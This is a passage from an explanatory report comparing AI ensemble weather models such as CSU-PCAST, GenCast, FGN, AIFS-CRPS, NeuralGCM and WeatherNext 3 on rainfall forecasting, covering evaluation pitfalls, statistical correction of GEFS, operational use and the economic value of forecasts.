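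FGN has the same problem, because Alet and colleagues trained it on ERA5 rain and scored it against ERA5 for 2023. It beat GenCast on the CRPS, the root-mean-square error and SEEPS, for both 12-hour and 24-hour totals. GenCast also learned from ERA5, so the comparison is fairer than one between an AI model and a physics-based ensemble. But it shows that FGN is better at predicting ERA5's rainfall, which differs somewhat from the rain that actually fell.

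Lang and colleagues scored 24-hour rainfall forecasts from AIFS-CRPS against weather station reports for February to September 2024. They compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which runs on a nine-kilometre grid. Both ensembles had 50 members. AIFS-CRPS was more accurate for about the first eight days and less accurate after that. Lang and colleagues think it did worse later probably because its members were too alike.

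Weather stations are clustered in some countries and stand on land, so the result is of little use for judging forecasts of rain at sea. But neither system was fitted to station reports. The most similar test of CSU-PCAST was the US check against Stage IV, in which it had no clear lead over GEFS.

The AIFS-CRPS test also included a version with grid points one degree apart, which forecast rain less accurately than ECMWF's ensemble but did well on temperature and upper-level winds. Some of the quarter-degree version's success therefore comes from its finer grid, which CSU-PCAST also uses.

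The satellite-trained version of NeuralGCM also beat ECMWF's ensemble in forecasts for 2020. Yuval (2026), in *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation*, reports that it did better on most averaged measures of 6-hour and 24-hour rain throughout the 15-day forecasts, including over land.

This is the closest published parallel to CSU-PCAST's main test, and it has the same weakness, because the model was both trained and evaluated on IMERG rainfall data. Each 280-kilometre NeuralGCM cell covers about as much ground as 100 CSU-PCAST cells at the equator, and Yuval considers NeuralGCM too coarse for operational forecasts.

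Google's newest system learns from satellite rainfall estimates and station observations. *WeatherNext 3*, the paper that describes it, reports a fine grid for surface variables, with a spacing of 0.1 degrees, or about 11 kilometres, and hourly time steps. The system also takes in the latest images from weather satellites that stay above one part of the Earth, so a new forecast can start every hour instead of only when a new analysis is available.

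The paper reports significantly better rainfall forecasts than earlier global models, both AI and physics-based, when checked against several reference records. Using several records makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the model having learned the errors of one. CSU-PCAST's use of satellite rain as a training target, which set it apart from GenCast and FGN, is no longer unusual.

| System | Rainfall record and test period | Grid and rain totals | Compared with | Result for rain |
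|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSU-PCAST | IMERG, 2023 | 0.25°, 6 hours | GEFS | Better in the first week, and to day 15 for light rain |
| GenCast | ERA5, 2019 | 0.25°, 12 and 24 hours | ECMWF ensemble | Better more often than not |
| FGN (WeatherNext 2) | ERA5, 2023 | 0.25°, 12 and 24 hours | GenCast | Better |
| AIFS-CRPS | Weather stations, February to September 2024 | 0.25°, 24 hours | ECMWF ensemble | Better to about day 8, then worse |
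| NeuralGCM | IMERG, 2020 | 280 km, 6 and 24 hours | ECMWF ensemble | Better to day 15 on most measures |
| FuXi-ENS | ERA5, 2018 | 0.25°, 6 hours | ECMWF ensemble | Rain not in the main result |
| WeatherNext 3 | Several records | 0.1°, hourly | Earlier AI and physics-based models | Better |

### Why the results can't be ranked

It is tempting to read down the last column and pick a winner, but every other column affects it. Take the opponent first. Suppose system A has a CRPS 10% lower than that of GEFS, and system B has one 5% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble. If ECMWF's own CRPS is 8% lower than that of GEFS, then on a scale where GEFS scores 1, system A scores 0.90 and system B scores

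0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87.

B is the better system, although its paper reports half the improvement. Even this calculation is valid only if all four systems forecast the same period and were scored against the same record.

A forecast's measured error can depend more on the grid than on the model. If 20 mm falls in one of four neighbouring cells and the forecast puts it in another, merging the four cells into one cuts the average error from 10 mm to zero. Totals over 24 hours hide timing errors in the same way.

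Even the number of members affects the score. By the formula for the ordinary CRPS, a perfect ensemble of 56 members scores 1.5% better than a perfect ensemble of 30. That difference matters because FGN's average lead over GenCast at single points was only 6.5%.

No published test found so far scores CSU-PCAST and another AI ensemble against the same rainfall record. The closest 2026 study is Schmitt and colleagues' comparison of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with the original and retrained versions of AIFS-CRPS. Adding CSU-PCAST to that comparison would be more informative than another year of scoring it against GEFS.

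Xiong and Chen could do something similar without running a rival model. According to Alet and colleagues, Google has published GenCast's operational forecasts for 2022 and 2023, on the same quarter-degree grid as CSU-PCAST, whose test year is 2023. They would have to add CSU-PCAST's six-hour rainfall totals in pairs to match GenCast's 12-hour steps, and use the same number of members from each ensemble.

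GenCast's operational forecasts start from ECMWF's analyses and CSU-PCAST's start from those of GFS, so a lead for GenCast in that test could come from the starting data rather than from its diffusion method. To separate the two, CSU-PCAST would also have to run from ECMWF's analyses. A user who only wants the better rainfall forecast has little need to know which one caused the lead.

### Correcting GEFS instead of replacing it

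GEFS itself, with a statistical correction, is a rival that needs less extra computing than any of these. The weather service already runs GEFS, so applying the correction takes very little more.

NOAA's Physical Sciences Laboratory, where several of CSU-PCAST's authors work, already publishes forecasts of this kind. Its web page *Experimental Subseasonal Precipitation Accumulation Outlooks* shows total rain over the contiguous United States for week 1 (days 0.5 to 7.5), week 2 (days 7.5 to 14.5) and weeks 3 and 4 combined. The maps give the probability that the total will be above or below the local median for the time of year. They sensibly leave areas white where neither probability reaches 55%, since the forecast offers little guidance there.

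The outlooks show the raw GEFS forecast next to two corrected versions. The more conventional one describes the possible rainfall with a censored, shifted gamma distribution. A gamma distribution has a long right tail, which suits rain because most totals are modest and a few are very large. The method shifts the curve to the left and counts everything below zero as no rain, so one curve gives the chance of a dry period and of each amount.

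The simplest gamma curve is the exponential, which makes the arithmetic easy. Give it an average of 10 mm and shift it left by 3 mm. The chance of no rain is the part of the original curve below 3 mm:

1 − e^(−3/10) = 26%.

The chance of more than 20 mm is the part above 23 mm:

e^(−23/10) = 10%.

The correction learns from past cases how the curve should change with the raw forecast. If GEFS has tended to forecast 15 mm when 10 mm fell, the fitted curve corrects for the excess. If its members have tended to be too similar, the curve is wider than the ensemble's spread.

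The other correction, which Rochelle Worsnop and colleagues describe in *RUFCO*, uses a neural network and has three parts. One part treats the GEFS rain forecast as an image and combines it with latitude, longitude and elevation. Another adjusts the result for the time of year. The third, which they call a climatological off-ramp, learns when the forecast has too little information to be useful and moves the probabilities back towards the long-term record.

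CSU-PCAST has no such fallback. Averaging its members, or counting how many predict a given outcome, would weaken false detail at long lead times if the members differed enough, but they are too similar.

Worsnop and colleagues tested both corrections on 20 years of past GEFS forecasts. In week 1, every method beat climatology. The results after that were:

| Share of the area where the forecast was significantly better than climatology | RUFCO | Conventional correction |
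|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 82 to 94% | 76 to 90% |
| Week 3 | 65 to 85% | 12 to 37% |

These percentages measure how widely the forecasts beat climatology but not by how much, and with 20 years of data, even a small gain can be statistically significant. The neural network smoothed out differences between places, so the conventional method could do better where GEFS's errors change sharply over short distances.

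Still, the week-2 result shows that GEFS contains useful information about rain in the second week, at least for weekly totals over the United States, and that methods that need little computing power can extract it. CSU-PCAST's evaluation leaves that question open. CSU-PCAST beats the raw GEFS on light rain at day 14, but anyone interested in week 2 could use a corrected GEFS forecast instead.

CSU-PCAST could enter the same contest, since its forecasts reach day 15 and so cover the first two weeks. For each week, adding up the 28 six-hour maps in each of its 30 scenarios would give 30 rainfall totals. The share of totals above the local median would be the probability of above-median rainfall. The outlooks use a half-degree grid and a US rainfall record called PRISM, which CSU-PCAST hasn't been trained on.

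A better comparison would correct both systems, but GEFS has an advantage there that CSU-PCAST's speed can't easily overcome. The team could feasibly run one CSU-PCAST forecast for each day of a 20-year period, since the roughly 7,300 forecasts would take 76 days on three chips at 15 minutes each. But the network trained on the weather of 1998 to 2018. Its forecasts for those years would probably be better than its forecasts of new weather, so a correction based on them would be too small. Only the years from 2020 on avoid this problem, and the team would have to set some of those aside for testing.

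Xiong and Chen could run a shorter trial with the existing forecasts for 2023, fitting a simple correction to both systems on alternate fortnights and scoring them on the rest. They would need to leave gaps between the two sets so that the same storm does not appear in both. One year provides little data on heavy rain, but it would be enough to show how much of CSU-PCAST's advantage in light rain remains after the correction.

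### AI ensembles in daily service

ECMWF made an ensemble version of its AI system operational in July 2025 and runs it alongside its physics-based ensemble. In December 2024, Lang and colleagues had written that ECMWF was running its single-forecast AI model semi-operationally four times a day, and that they intended AIFS-CRPS for experimental real-time use.

The US weather service followed in December 2025 with AIGEFS, an AI ensemble of 31 members, and a hybrid that combines its members with those of GEFS. AIGEFS is now the most obvious rival for CSU-PCAST because it serves the same American forecasters, covers the whole globe and already runs daily. The service would have little reason to adopt a research system that beats GEFS but not AIGEFS, unless it were clearly better at forecasting rain.

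We found no evaluation of AIGEFS's rainfall forecasts by the US weather service. ECMWF's own researchers ran the station test of AIFS-CRPS, which covers only eight months of 2024 and uses a version older than the operational one.

In China, AI models ran alongside conventional forecasts as Typhoon Dolphin approached in August 2026. Hall and Yang name Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Fengwu. Sun Zhi, chief technology officer of Techwind, which develops industrial uses of Fengwu, told them that the model had predicted the landfall five days ahead to within 30 minutes and 30 kilometres.

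That forecast is impressive, but it covers only one storm, and the account comes from a company with an interest in the model. It also concerns the storm's path, and a model can predict the path correctly but get the amount of rain wrong. Sun Zhi acknowledged that AI models still lag behind conventional ones at predicting a storm's strength. Hall and Yang expect forecasters to use both kinds of model for some time.

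The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado uses AI to estimate the chance of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind up to eight days ahead, in its *Medium-range Real-time AI NWP Convective Hazard Forecasts*. Every day, the centre runs the AI models Pangu-Weather and Fengwu 52 times each, mostly from the starting states of ECMWF's ensemble. Another neural network converts each of the 104 forecasts into the probability of a severe-weather report within 40 kilometres.

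This is one way to use an AI ensemble without relying on all of its output. The AI models forecast the large-scale weather, and a separate network, trained on what followed such forecasts in the past, estimates the hazard. In 2026, NCAR added forecasts based on the average of 64 WeatherNext 2 members, which Google DeepMind produces in real time.

Google announced in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) that its newest model now supplies forecasts to Search, Gemini and Maps, and that businesses can get them through its cloud service. Many people may already see AI rainfall forecasts without knowing which model made them. On its *WeatherNext 3* page, Google DeepMind calls the model the first global one to produce a new forecast every hour.

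CSU-PCAST does not appear to run in real time anywhere. Xiong and Chen's results come from 2023 forecasts that they produced afterwards. The design allows live use because the system starts from GFS analyses, but a daily service also has to handle late or missing data and GFS upgrades that change the analyses the network receives.

NCAR's page lists an operational hazard product from Colorado State University, but this is a separate system that applies random forests, a much simpler kind of machine learning, to GEFS output.

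Joel Gratz, founding meteorologist of the forecasting company OpenSnow, said at a panel in Denver that AI's real advantage was speed. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that he looked forward to running a forecast 50 or 100 times, and eventually 1,000 times, to see the probabilities.

### What users have gained

A more accurate forecast is worth something only if it changes what people do. Meteorologists estimate this with a measure called relative economic value, which extends the comparison of costs and losses that a dam operator faces:

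value = (cost with climatology − cost with the forecast) ÷ (cost with climatology − cost with a perfect forecast).

A value of 0 means the forecast saves nothing compared with knowing how often floods usually happen, and 1 means it saves as much as a perfect forecast would.

Take the earlier operator, who pays 10 for a release or 50 for an unprepared flood. With floods in 5 of every 100 periods, never acting costs 250. With a perfect forecast, five releases cost 50. Now let a real forecast prompt eight releases, four of them unnecessary, and miss one flood. The cost is 80 + 50 = 130, and the value is

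(250 − 130) ÷ (250 − 50) = 0.6.

Price and colleagues calculated how much GenCast's forecasts of extreme heat are worth to people deciding whether to take precautions. For one-day-ahead forecasts of temperatures that a place reaches about once in seven years, GenCast was worth 1.9 times as much as ECMWF's ensemble to a user whose precaution costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent. The calculation isn't based on observations of real users, and it assumes that each user already knows the best probability at which to act, so it gives an upper limit on the savings. The same calculation for CSU-PCAST and heavy rain would show whether its gains over GEFS in the first week are large enough to change any decisions.

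Farmers in India have used AI rainfall forecasts. Yuval describes a pilot by the University of Chicago and India's agriculture ministry to predict the start of the monsoon, when many farmers decide whether to sow. Sowing too early risks losing the seed to a dry spell, while waiting too long shortens the growing season. After testing several models, the team chose NeuralGCM and one other, and built a forecasting tool that went into use in the summer of 2025.

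The monsoon's arrival is a large-scale change that develops over days or weeks, so a model with 280-kilometre cells can help predict it even though it can't forecast a storm over one village. This is a very different task from producing CSU-PCAST's six-hour maps. Yuval reports no measured effect on harvests or incomes. To test for an effect, the organisers could send the forecasts to randomly chosen villages and compare farmers' sowing dates and incomes there with those in villages that didn't receive them.
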